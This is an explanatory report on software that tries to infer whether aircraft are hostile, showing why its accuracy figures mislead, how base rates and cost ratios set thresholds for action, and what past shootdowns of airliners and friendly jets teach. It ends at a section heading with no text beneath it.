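| Type | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone or uncertain type | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The published definitions overlap in the middle row, where an attacking aircraft fits both "hostile" and "suspicious". This row includes "bomber or airliner", so an airliner that the software has not yet identified could be labelled hostile because of how it turned. In the top row, no fighter can be non-hostile, and even one that flies away from the drone is suspicious.

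A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, uses six numbers to assign the label for each second. Three are the total belief in each row of types, and three are the fraction of that second during which each attack rule held.

The software then combines the labels over time. A pilot can break off an attack, so old evidence may be misleading. If the latest evidence differs from the accumulated estimate by more than a set threshold, the software discards that estimate and starts again. In one demonstration, the software labelled a fighter suspicious at first, hostile when it turned towards the observing aircraft, and suspicious again when it left.

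### What the 93% accuracy measures

The software labeled intent correctly 93% of the time. Its decision tree alone was just as accurate. Combining the tree's results over time with the ordinary Dempster's rule reduced accuracy to 85%, because early evidence outweighed later changes. Restarting the combination after a conflict in the evidence avoided that loss and made the software more confident, but no more accurate than the tree alone.

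Combining slices can overstate the confidence that an aircraft is hostile. If each one-second slice assigns 0.7 to hostile and leaves 0.3 undecided, Dempster's rule gives a belief in hostile of 0.91 after two slices and 0.998 after five. The rule treats the slices as independent evidence, but they all come from one aircraft on one smooth path, and a mistake about its type would probably affect them all.

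A more basic problem is that Bhutia and colleagues decided which slices were attacks using the same three geometric rules whose results they gave to the decision tree. They combined those results with the aircraft's known type to produce the intent label. The tree therefore had to relearn the label's definition from inputs that were part of that definition. Since it received the rules' results directly, most of its errors probably came from wrong guesses about the aircraft's type.

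The 93% figure measures how well the software reproduces its designers' rules. It does not measure how often a pilot whose aircraft meets those rules intends to attack, because the simulation contains no pilots with purposes of their own. The published intent results also give only overall accuracy, not the share of harmless aircraft that the software labelled hostile.

The researchers tested how well the system tolerates poor measurements by adding random errors to its inputs. Intent accuracy fell from 92.7% at a noise level of 0.1 to 87.2% at 0.3 and 81.0% at 0.5. Type accuracy fell less, from 87.5% to 82.1%. The noise levels apply to rescaled inputs, so they do not translate directly into metres or degrees. The errors were also independent of one another, whereas a jammed receiver or a track that has switched to the wrong aircraft can produce consistently wrong data for many seconds.

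### Where the simulated aircraft came from

The researchers had no public recordings of air combat to learn from, so they generated 500 encounters for each of the eight types. A computer searched for starting positions and movements that kept each aircraft within set limits on altitude, speed, climb, turning and acceleration. For the attacking parts of an encounter, it also searched for paths that met attack conditions based on the same distance and angles as the rules.

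Some of the limits are unrealistic. Military helicopters could fly at up to 250 metres per second, far faster than any real helicopter. Airliners could reach 45,000 feet but never flew faster than 105 metres per second, although a real airliner cruises at about 240. Under the published limits, only fighters and missiles could fly at 240 metres per second and 35,000 feet. The software also uses how an aircraft turns, climbs and reflects radar, so it might still recognise a cruising airliner, but no airliner in its training data had that combination of speed and altitude.

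### The same rules on final approach

Bhutia and colleagues tested their rules in simulated combat, not at an airfield. But the rules are simple enough to apply by hand to ordinary landing traffic, which an armed drone using them could encounter when it came in to land.

Suppose a drone is on final approach at 60 metres per second. Another aircraft is 3,000 metres behind it and 800 metres to one side, flying at 75 metres per second and angled 10 degrees towards the runway's extended centreline. It is about to join the same approach. For simplicity, both aircraft are at the same height.

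The drone and the other aircraft are about 3,105 metres apart and closing at about 17 metres per second, which meets the first rule. The other aircraft is 14.9 degrees off the drone's tail, and its nose points 4.9 degrees away from the drone, well within the limit. Their headings differ by 10 degrees, which meets the third rule. If neither aircraft changed course or speed, all three rules would hold for about 45 seconds.

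If the other aircraft is a friendly fighter coming home, it meets the definition of hostile. The software could apply that label almost at once, since it correctly recognised more than three-quarters of simulated fighters from the first second. An airliner on the same path would be labelled suspicious, and an aircraft that might be a bomber or an airliner could receive either label.

The fighter's pilot has done nothing unusual. The software reaches the wrong answer because joining an approach behind a slower aircraft fits its rules for an attack from behind. An IFF reply could identify the fighter as friendly, but the software does not take IFF as an input. It also has no airfield map or radio input, so it cannot use the landing clearance that would explain the fighter's path. Of the six cues that Navy crews weighed most heavily, it uses only altitude.

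More accurate radar would not help in this example because every measurement is already exact. Adding IFF would help with friendly aircraft whose equipment works. To judge whether any other aircraft is hostile, the software would first have to estimate its navigational intent, because the best evidence that an approaching aircraft is harmless is often that it is coming in to land.

### Other air-combat studies

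Several other recent studies report even higher accuracy. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to classify another aircraft's intent as attack, retreat, electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance or feint. The network used nine measurements over 12 time steps, including whether the other aircraft's radar was on. Its accuracy was 98% with complete data, 93% with a fifth missing and 73% with half missing.

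All six categories describe military activity, so the network would have to assign one of them even to an airliner. The labels also record the judgement of experienced decision-makers, so a high score again means that the network's output matches their judgement.

The result for feints, or pretended attacks, is a reason to doubt that the data were realistic. The network recognised 98% of them, but a convincing feint should look like a real attack until the pilot breaks off. Such a high score suggests the feints in the data were unusually easy to recognise.

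*A BiLSTM+Attention Method for Predicting the Intentions of Air Combat Targets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts where the other aircraft will go and assesses the threat before and after the predicted movement. It scored 96.6% at predicting intentions in combat between two pairs of aircraft, a step beyond one-on-one encounters. *A data-knowledge dual-driven method for formation target intention recognition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge the intent of whole formations. It is meant to help air-defence commanders, who would still make the tactical decisions.

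Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UAV air combat intention recognition based on IC-SOR-DEN*, also argue that existing methods combine evidence using strongly subjective rules. They add rules derived from statistics to those written by experts, and use a predicted flight path to correct faulty or missing evidence. In simulated tests, this made the results more precise and more credible. But statistics can replace expert opinion only if someone has recorded what the pilots in the data were trying to do, and simulated data includes only the intentions that the simulation's designers chose.

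Some studies use "intent" to mean where an aircraft will fly next, not whether it is hostile. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, built software that helps a reconnaissance drone get past enemy aircraft. Its intent module predicts the future paths of aircraft already labeled hostile in the simulation. The drone completed 88% of its simulated missions, but this figure doesn't measure how well the software can tell enemies from bystanders.

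Software can also recognise a manoeuvre without inferring the reason for it. This is a more modest task than recognising hostile intent, and the result is easier to verify. *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains*, by researchers at two Australian universities and the country's Defence Science and Technology Group, considers five behaviours, including straight flight and direct pursuit. Its software calculates the path that each behaviour would produce and compares it with the observed path. The closer the match, the more probable the behaviour. In simulation, the correct behaviour was always among those the software recognised.

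### Looking for unusual traffic

The US Navy has also funded a different approach, in which software learns normal traffic patterns and picks out aircraft that depart from them. An award record, *Aircraft Intent Inference based on Real-Time ADS-B Data Processing*, describes a first-phase contract that ran from November 2019 to April 2020. The contractor, an Oregon company called The Innovation Laboratory, proposed to characterise aircraft intent from live ADS-B broadcasts. Software that learns air corridors, such as ATAC's, could detect when an aircraft is close to a commercial air route. This is one of the crews' six main cues, and the system from India lacks it.

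In June 2026 the Navy asked small companies for a broader version to protect its ships. According to HigherGov's *Anomalous Behavior Detection and Alerting for Congested Maritime Environments*, the software must combine ADS-B broadcasts from aircraft, equivalent broadcasts from ships, and radar contacts in every direction, since not every aircraft or ship broadcasts. The Navy also wants it to work without large stores of past traffic data, which is difficult because the method depends on knowing what normal traffic looks like.

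The Navy's request is for software that flags unusual aircraft, which is a less demanding task than labeling them hostile. The software must give the reasons for each flag and a confidence level, and a human operator then looks more closely. A false alert takes up some of the operator's time, but it could do much more harm if another system treated it as a finding of hostile intent.

### No shared test

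Accuracy figures from different studies cannot be ranked, because each team builds its own data and chooses its own categories of intention. Niu and colleagues list five earlier studies that use between four and eight categories, and only one of the studies has a category for civilian flights. Bhutia and colleagues note that no common public benchmark exists, so they compared their system only with simpler methods on their own data.

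The shortage of data affects related work too. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *An air target intention data extension and recognition model*, name it as one of the two problems they address. *Explainable Recognition of Complex Flight Maneuvers via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that manoeuvre recognition has no standard public dataset either, and uses flights recorded in DCS World, a combat flight simulator. *Air Target ISAR Recognition Based on Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* uses radar images calculated from computer models of an Airbus A320, two bombers and three other military aircraft, because there was no public set of measured images.

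One project that did release its code and data shows that a high score on simulated flights can be misleading. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a network that sorts the flight patterns of small drones into six classes of intent. It was right 94.9% of the time, but a basic method using eight summary statistics scored 89.9% on the same data. In a related test on groups of drones, the basic method scored 99.5% and the network 98.5%. The networks had a clearer advantage when the measurements were noisy, and performance on noisy data matters more for real sensors.

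Most studies do not report such a simple comparison, so it is hard to know how much of their accuracy comes from easy data. Bayizere also checked the simulated harmless flights against 600 real aircraft tracks but reports no similar check for the simulated attacks.

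## When a hostile label is strong enough to act on

Suppose someone built a classifier for hostile intent that correctly labeled 95% of hostile aircraft and 95% of harmless aircraft in real traffic. A drone or its operator would still have to decide what to do about each hostile label. That decision depends on the classifier's accuracy, how common hostile aircraft are in that airspace, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

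### The same label in two places

The base rate is the share of all observed aircraft that are hostile. Bayes' rule combines it with the catch rate (the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier labels hostile) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless aircraft that it labels hostile):

share of hostile labels that are right = (catch rate × base rate) / [catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

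The table applies this to a million aircraft near a busy airfield, where 1 in 10,000 is hostile, and to a million in a combat zone, where 1 in 10 is. Both base rates are invented.

| | Airfield | Combat zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 100 | 100,000 |
| Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 95 | 95,000 |
| Harmless aircraft labelled hostile | 49,995 | 45,000 |
| **Share of hostile labels that are right** | **0.2%** | **68%** |

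The classifier is 95% accurate in both places, but near the airfield only about one hostile label in 527 is correct. Software that labeled every aircraft harmless would be 99.99% accurate there and would never detect an attack. One hostile aircraft in 10,000 is also a high rate for a civilian airport in peacetime. At 500 flights a day, that rate would mean one hostile aircraft every 20 days, and the classifier would raise about 25 false alarms a day.

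A better classifier would help, but its false-alarm rate would have to fall a long way. For half of the hostile labels near the airfield to be right, it could mislabel at most about one harmless aircraft in 10,500. For 95% to be right, the limit is about one in 200,000. Designers of alarms for computer networks face the same problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and that rates as low as one in a thousand were rare.

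An air force could test how often the system raises false alarms, because harmless aircraft are plentiful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200,000, it would need about 600,000 independent harmless flights with no false alarms. The share of real attackers the system catches is much harder to test, because real attacks are rare and the next attacker may behave differently from past ones.

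### Who sets the prior

A drone that takes off from a shared airfield, flies to a combat zone and returns can meet the conditions in both columns of the table within a few hours. If its software still uses the combat-zone base rate as its prior on the way home, it will report a 68% probability of hostility for hostile labels that are right 0.2% of the time. It will dismiss most real attackers if it still uses the airfield's prior in the combat zone.

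In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for a US air-defence organisation, Ralston (1999) proposed that intelligence staff estimate the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft and commanders judge how serious errors would be. The estimate needs regular revision. In Ralston's example, friends rise from 90% to 99% of unidentified aircraft after several days of a successful air campaign, which cuts the odds that any one of them is hostile by a factor of 11.

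A prototype at a German air-defence control centre worked in a similar way. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe tables of losses that staff prepare for each alert state, from peace to war. The software recommends the option with the lowest expected loss, and an operator decides. They reported that imprecise priors caused no problem when the sensors were well understood. That is plausible if a prior is wrong by a factor of two, but the two base rates in the table differ by a factor of a thousand.

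If nobody sets a prior, the classifier's default prior is the mix of aircraft in its training data. Bhutia and colleagues simulated equal numbers of eight aircraft types, so bombers, fighters and missiles made up three-eighths of their encounters. Suppose a classifier trained on that mix correctly gives a 95% probability that an aircraft is one of those three types. In airspace where only 1 aircraft in 10,000 is one of them, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.3%. The correction is simple if the original probabilities are accurate, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains for medical classifiers, but it requires knowing the new base rate.

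A person checking the label may also neglect the base rate. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a city's taxis were green and 15% were blue. A witness who was right 80% of the time said that the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but most people answered more than 50%, and some more than 80%, according to *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007). In a later experiment, people trained to distinguish "the chance of this evidence if the claim is true" from "the chance that the claim is true given this evidence" made the mistake less often.

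### From probability to action

Let p be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, F the cost of acting against a harmless aircraft, and M the cost of failing to act against a hostile one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 80%. If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Even in the combat zone, the probability that an aircraft is hostile after a single hostile label is well below 95%.

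Less drastic actions need less evidence. The cost ratios below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | F : M | Threshold | Airfield label (0.2%) | Combat-zone label (68%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Warn by radio | 1 : 100 | 1% | No | Yes |
| Move away | 1 : 20 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Fire | 20 : 1 | 95% | No | No |

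The ratios also depend on where the drone is. Moving away does little harm in open sky, but abandoning a final approach can push the drone into other traffic. If that risk raised the ratio to 1 : 4, the threshold for moving away would be 20%.

Each threshold in the table is for choosing between an action and doing nothing. A drone usually has other options, which raise the threshold for firing. If turning away would defeat four attacks out of five, the expected harm from not firing falls to a fifth, and the threshold rises from 95% to 99%. When a drone is defending only itself, losing it is also a small harm compared with killing an airliner's passengers, so a ratio of 20 to 1 may be far too low.

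Ralston applied the same reasoning to five labels, from "friend" through three grades of "unknown" to "hostile". With 10% of aircraft hostile and the invented penalties, an aircraft had to be at least 90% likely to be hostile to get the "hostile" label. "Unknown, assume enemy" began at 41%, and aircraft below 9% were labelled "friend". About 96% of the "hostile" labels would have been right. But the four hypothetical sources of evidence were mediocre, so only 13% of hostile aircraft were labelled "hostile", while 65% were labelled "unknown, assume enemy".

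When Ralston raised the share of friendly aircraft to 99%, no combination of readings justified a hostile label. Even if all four sources had pointed to an enemy, the probability that the aircraft was hostile would have been only about 73%. The rule with the lowest expected loss in that case was never to engage.

### More looks at the same aircraft

When evidence is weak, the obvious remedy is to collect more. *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes software that identifies drone types more accurately the longer the radars observe them. In *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), the result of one look becomes the prior for the next. With the 95% classifier, each hostile label multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Four in a row would raise that probability from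 1 in 10,000 to about 93%.

This assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. If so, after four looks near the airfield, 81 hostile aircraft and only 6 harmless ones would have four hostile labels each. But a fighter joining the approach behind a drone can match the same rules for an attack on every look. Suppose 1% of harmless aircraft are labelled hostile every time, while the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. About 10,000 harmless aircraft would then get four hostile labels, and only 0.8% of all aircraft with four hostile labels would be hostile. More looks could not raise that share above about 1%.

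*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula for votes whose errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth no more than about ten independent ones. The loss can also be large in practice. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculated that combining a set of epidemic forecasts would have improved them by 97% if their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated, but the observed improvement was 34%.

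Software can avoid some of this false confidence. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a road-traffic system that counts a new view of an object only if it differs enough from earlier views. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns against counting a measurement twice when it arrives by two routes. A drone could make this mistake if it shared a hostile label over a data link, received the label back from another unit, and counted it as confirmation.

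A different kind of evidence helps more than another observation of the same kind. Ralston added three independent sources: whether an aircraft followed airspace procedures, where it had come from, and whether it had done anything hostile. This cut the share of friendly aircraft labelled hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still caught half of the hostile aircraft. At an airfield, a landing clearance heard on the radio could help in a similar way.

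### Confidence in new conditions

The action threshold is useful only if the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that aircraft rated 95% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile 95% of the time. Software calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained radar detectors on recordings of the sea and tested them in other conditions. The detectors had to distinguish targets from sea clutter, a much simpler task than judging hostility, yet they often remained confident when wrong. Error rates estimated from their average confidence were off by 32 percentage points on average, with mild and severe failures weighted equally.

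If a hostility estimate were too high by the same margin, aircraft rated 95% likely to be hostile would be hostile only 63% of the time. Counting the harm of a missed threat as 1 and of a wrongful attack as 20, the expected harm would be 7.4 from firing and 0.63 from holding fire.

Zang and colleagues reduced the average error to about 2 points by comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. This comparison would be harder for a drone flying between an airfield and a combat zone, because the true mix changes along the way. The method can also miss errors that leave the overall mix unchanged, such as labelling one airliner hostile and one attacker harmless.

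Distrusting everything unfamiliar is not a complete answer either, because an unusual input is not the same as a wrong prediction. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), which concerns identifying radio transmitters, makes this distinction and proposes assessing each prediction separately and withholding the unreliable ones.

### Waiting and declining to decide

Waiting can produce better evidence. *Sequential detection of Markov targets with trajectory estimation* (2008) describes radar tests that keep collecting data until the evidence is strong enough, though they occasionally need long observations. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, argues that a pause might have saved a British jet that an American missile battery shot down in 2003.

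Waiting also leaves the drone with fewer options. In the earlier example of two fast jets, the drone has 100 seconds before it comes within missile range and needs 25 to turn away. After 75 seconds it can no longer escape by turning, and firing may be its only defence. It would do better to turn early and keep observing. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the gap stops closing once the drone has turned away, which gives its operator more time. The other pilot's response is further evidence of intent, although a pilot who only wants to identify the drone might follow it too.

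Software can also leave an aircraft unlabeled. Ralston considered a system that could label no more than 1% of friendly aircraft hostile and no more than 1% of hostile aircraft friendly. It met those limits by leaving a large share of aircraft unlabeled, but someone still has to decide how to treat them. According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), forces normally have preprogrammed responses to friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft, while responding to an unknown one carries a high risk.

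For years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), an aircraft had to prove itself friendly, and crews would almost certainly treat one that failed as hostile. At a shared airport, that rule would put every airliner at risk, since airliners have no military IFF key. A better default there is to keep a safe distance and keep watching. The operator also needs to know why the software hasn't assigned a label. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. The operator may need to check the sensors if the evidence conflicts, but may only need to look again if evidence is missing.

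### When an opponent shapes the evidence

The calculations so far treat the catch rate and false-alarm rate as fixed, but an opponent can change both. *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning* (Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes inferring a drone's intention from observation alone as "inherently unreliable", even before considering deception.

Suppose attackers in the combat zone imitate civil traffic well enough to cut the catch rate from 95% to 20%. The share of hostile labels that are right then falls from 68% to 31%, and the share of harmless labels that are wrong rises from 0.6% to about 9%.

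An outsider can also make harmless aircraft look threatening. Spoofed satellite navigation could make airliners appear to leave their usual corridors, and forged ADS-B messages could add aircraft that do not exist. If this raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 50%, only 17% of hostile labels in the combat zone would be right. An enemy could therefore trick a force that fires on weak evidence into attacking civilians or its own side. In an interview on Iranian state television, Iranian pilots claimed that their raid caused the confusion in which a Kuwaiti jet shot down three American fighters in March 2026 (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

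Evidence that is hard to fake deserves more weight. An encrypted IFF reply is hard to fake, but it can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. Radar can show that an aircraft is reporting a false position, but this check does not catch an attacker that is actually flying an airliner's route.

### When missed threats matter more

A high threshold for firing will let some attackers through, and they may kill people. In *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, an Australian air force study of catastrophic errors, Maclean (2017) warns that in military operations, not deciding can be even riskier than deciding.

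On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained much of the Army's investigation. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a report that militias were discussing an attack. An unknown object later appeared on the radar while the watch team was following an American drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and it struck four minutes later.

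Officials first told AP that troops might have mistaken the attacker for the returning American drone. The watch team later told investigators that they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The militants may also have timed the attack to coincide with the landing.

Commanders had rated Tower 22 as less likely to be attacked than other bases, and had refused its requests for better radar and a system that could shoot down drones. Their low estimate of the risk therefore weakened the base's defences and made it harder to discover that the estimate was wrong. But even weak evidence was enough for the watch team to sound an alarm. If waking 350 people for nothing is a thousandth as bad as failing to warn them of a real attack, a 0.1% probability of attack justifies the alarm.

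The case for firing on weaker evidence is strongest when people on the ground cannot reach shelter, hostile aircraft are common, and the target is unlikely to have anyone on board. If a wrongful shot would destroy only a small drone, while failing to shoot down a hostile aircraft could kill several people, the second error might be treated as ten times worse than the first. Firing would then be justified when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 9%. But this assumes that operators know the target is a small drone, which the radars at Tower 22 could not show.

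A recent attack is also a good reason to raise the prior probability that an unidentified aircraft is hostile, but doing so puts friendly aircraft in more danger. The Kuwaiti jet fired on the American fighters shortly after an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. At a shared airport, the unidentified aircraft may be carrying 150 passengers, so the danger of a missed attack can justify sounding an alarm on much weaker evidence than firing would require.

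## Aircraft shot down by mistake

The Kuwaiti case is one of several in which people expecting an attack shot down an airliner or an aircraft from their own side. Such a mistake can begin when sensors supply wrong data, a person or computer misidentifies the aircraft, someone misjudges its intent, or a commander fires on evidence that is too weak. Investigators have published findings on four of the cases below, but most of the information about the two from 2026 comes from brief official statements and unnamed sources.

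### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The plane, Iran Air 655, was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and had just left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team investigated for the Department of Defense, and its *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

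The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, which had fired at its helicopter. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from desks in the control room. The captain, W. C. Rogers, was concentrating on the boats.

The crew labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it left the coast, because a standing order required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran. An airliner and a fighter from the same runway would therefore have first received the same label. An operator checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

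| Time after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 47 | 900 ft | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 min | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a code linked to F-14 fighters |
| 4 min | 28 | 7,000 ft | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 5 min | 20 | 10,000 ft | Held fire |
| 6 min | 16 | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, reported that it was descending |
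| 7 min | 12 | 12,370 ft | Turned the firing key five seconds later |
| 7 min 43 s | 8 | 13,500 ft | First missile hit |

The first serious error was in identification. An operator using the ship's IFF equipment read a military code that Iranian F-14s had used before. The airliner was sending only the ordinary code the control tower had assigned, and the ship's main system recorded it correctly throughout.

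The operator's equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance, and this setting did not adjust as an aircraft moved. It stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas had probably replied. Unusual layers of air that day carried radio signals much farther than normal. The code was probably genuine, but the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

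Word of an F-14 spread over the ship's internal voice circuits, and another operator added "F-14" to the track on the command display. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Nobody else questioned the F-14 label. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators thought the aircraft was an airliner. They said they told an officer, but he did not recall hearing it.

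### The descent that never happened

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, and was shouting by the end. The petty officer's console showed it climbing steadily. Three others on watch supported the report, though not necessarily independently. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed it on without checking the console in front of him. The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude.

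Investigators never fully explained the error. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The petty officer may also have read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers on the console.

Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height as it fell, about half a minute after the missile hit.

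Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. A British destroyer then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute or two before the launch, someone on the Vincennes called up the data for 4474, which showed the friendly aircraft flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, but two of the crew remembered its speed as 445 and 450. Investigators found that the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time, which rules out one kind of mix-up in the data link, but someone could still have asked for the airliner's old number and received the other aircraft's data.

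### Why the captain fired

Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the decision. Seven concerned the general situation, such as warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend and Iranian fighters having flown during an earlier sea battle. These could justify a higher prior probability that an aircraft was hostile, but none of them was evidence about this particular aircraft.

Much of the evidence about the aircraft also fitted an airliner. It had come from Bandar Abbas, it was emitting no radar signal the ship could detect, and it was flying towards the Vincennes. The ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of a civil air route, so any airliner on that route would have flown almost straight at it.

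The pilots also did not respond to repeated radio warnings. Five were on a military distress frequency, which airliners did not normally answer, and four were on the international one, which the busy pilots were probably not monitoring. None made clear which aircraft was being warned. A month earlier, a British Airways crew near Dubai had obeyed a warning that another US warship intended for an aircraft landing there, and their turn immediately brought them dangerously close to a different airliner.

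The best remaining evidence that the aircraft was a fighter and not an airliner was the reported military code and descent, and both reports were wrong. Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that neither was critical, since an attacker could send a civil code and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

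Rogers held fire at 20 nautical miles despite believing that the aircraft was an F-14, partly because it was emitting no radar signal. By the time he fired, he had heard that it was descending, but he was also running out of time, so the timing does not show whether the report of a descent led him to fire. He wanted to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles would become less effective and Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. He had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes.

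The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no one in the US Navy was culpable. It also recommended more training in the presence of civil traffic, an option to show altitude on the large screens, and IFF equipment that adjusts its distance setting to follow the selected aircraft.

The crew's mistakes also shaped the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's team found that it was flying slower than that, climbing and inside the corridor.

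### The Tornado returning to base

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base. It was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft.

The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

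According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on many types of missile from around the world, but the board of inquiry thought the rules should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent towards its base met those rules, so the computer classified it as a missile attacking the battery.

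IFF should have caught the error. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have given the battery's crew another chance to identify the Tornado, but perhaps not if a power failure had stopped all of its replies.

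The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through another battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the battery's crew might have known that friendly aircraft were returning along that route.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The whole sequence, from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction, took three minutes, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

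American investigators were more lenient, finding that the crew had followed existing rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had complied with their rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. It recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace, and the commander who reviewed its report added an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off.

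### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

In their 2021 final report, Iran's accident investigators traced the error to the missile unit's radar, which the crew had not realigned correctly after the unit moved. Its bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees, so the display showed the airliner, which was climbing towards the north-west, as an aircraft flying north-east towards the capital. The operator tried to report it to a command centre, received no reply, and fired without approval. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

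A better classifier might not have helped, because the radar was giving it the wrong direction of flight. But the airliner was broadcasting its position over ADS-B, and comparing that with the radar track could have revealed that the radar was misaligned.

The finding about the radar depends largely on what Iran disclosed. A Canadian government team examined the case separately in 2021. It concluded that the operator had probably decided alone and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. The team also said that Iran had not adequately explained how the misalignment and the other failures happened.

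### USS Gettysburg

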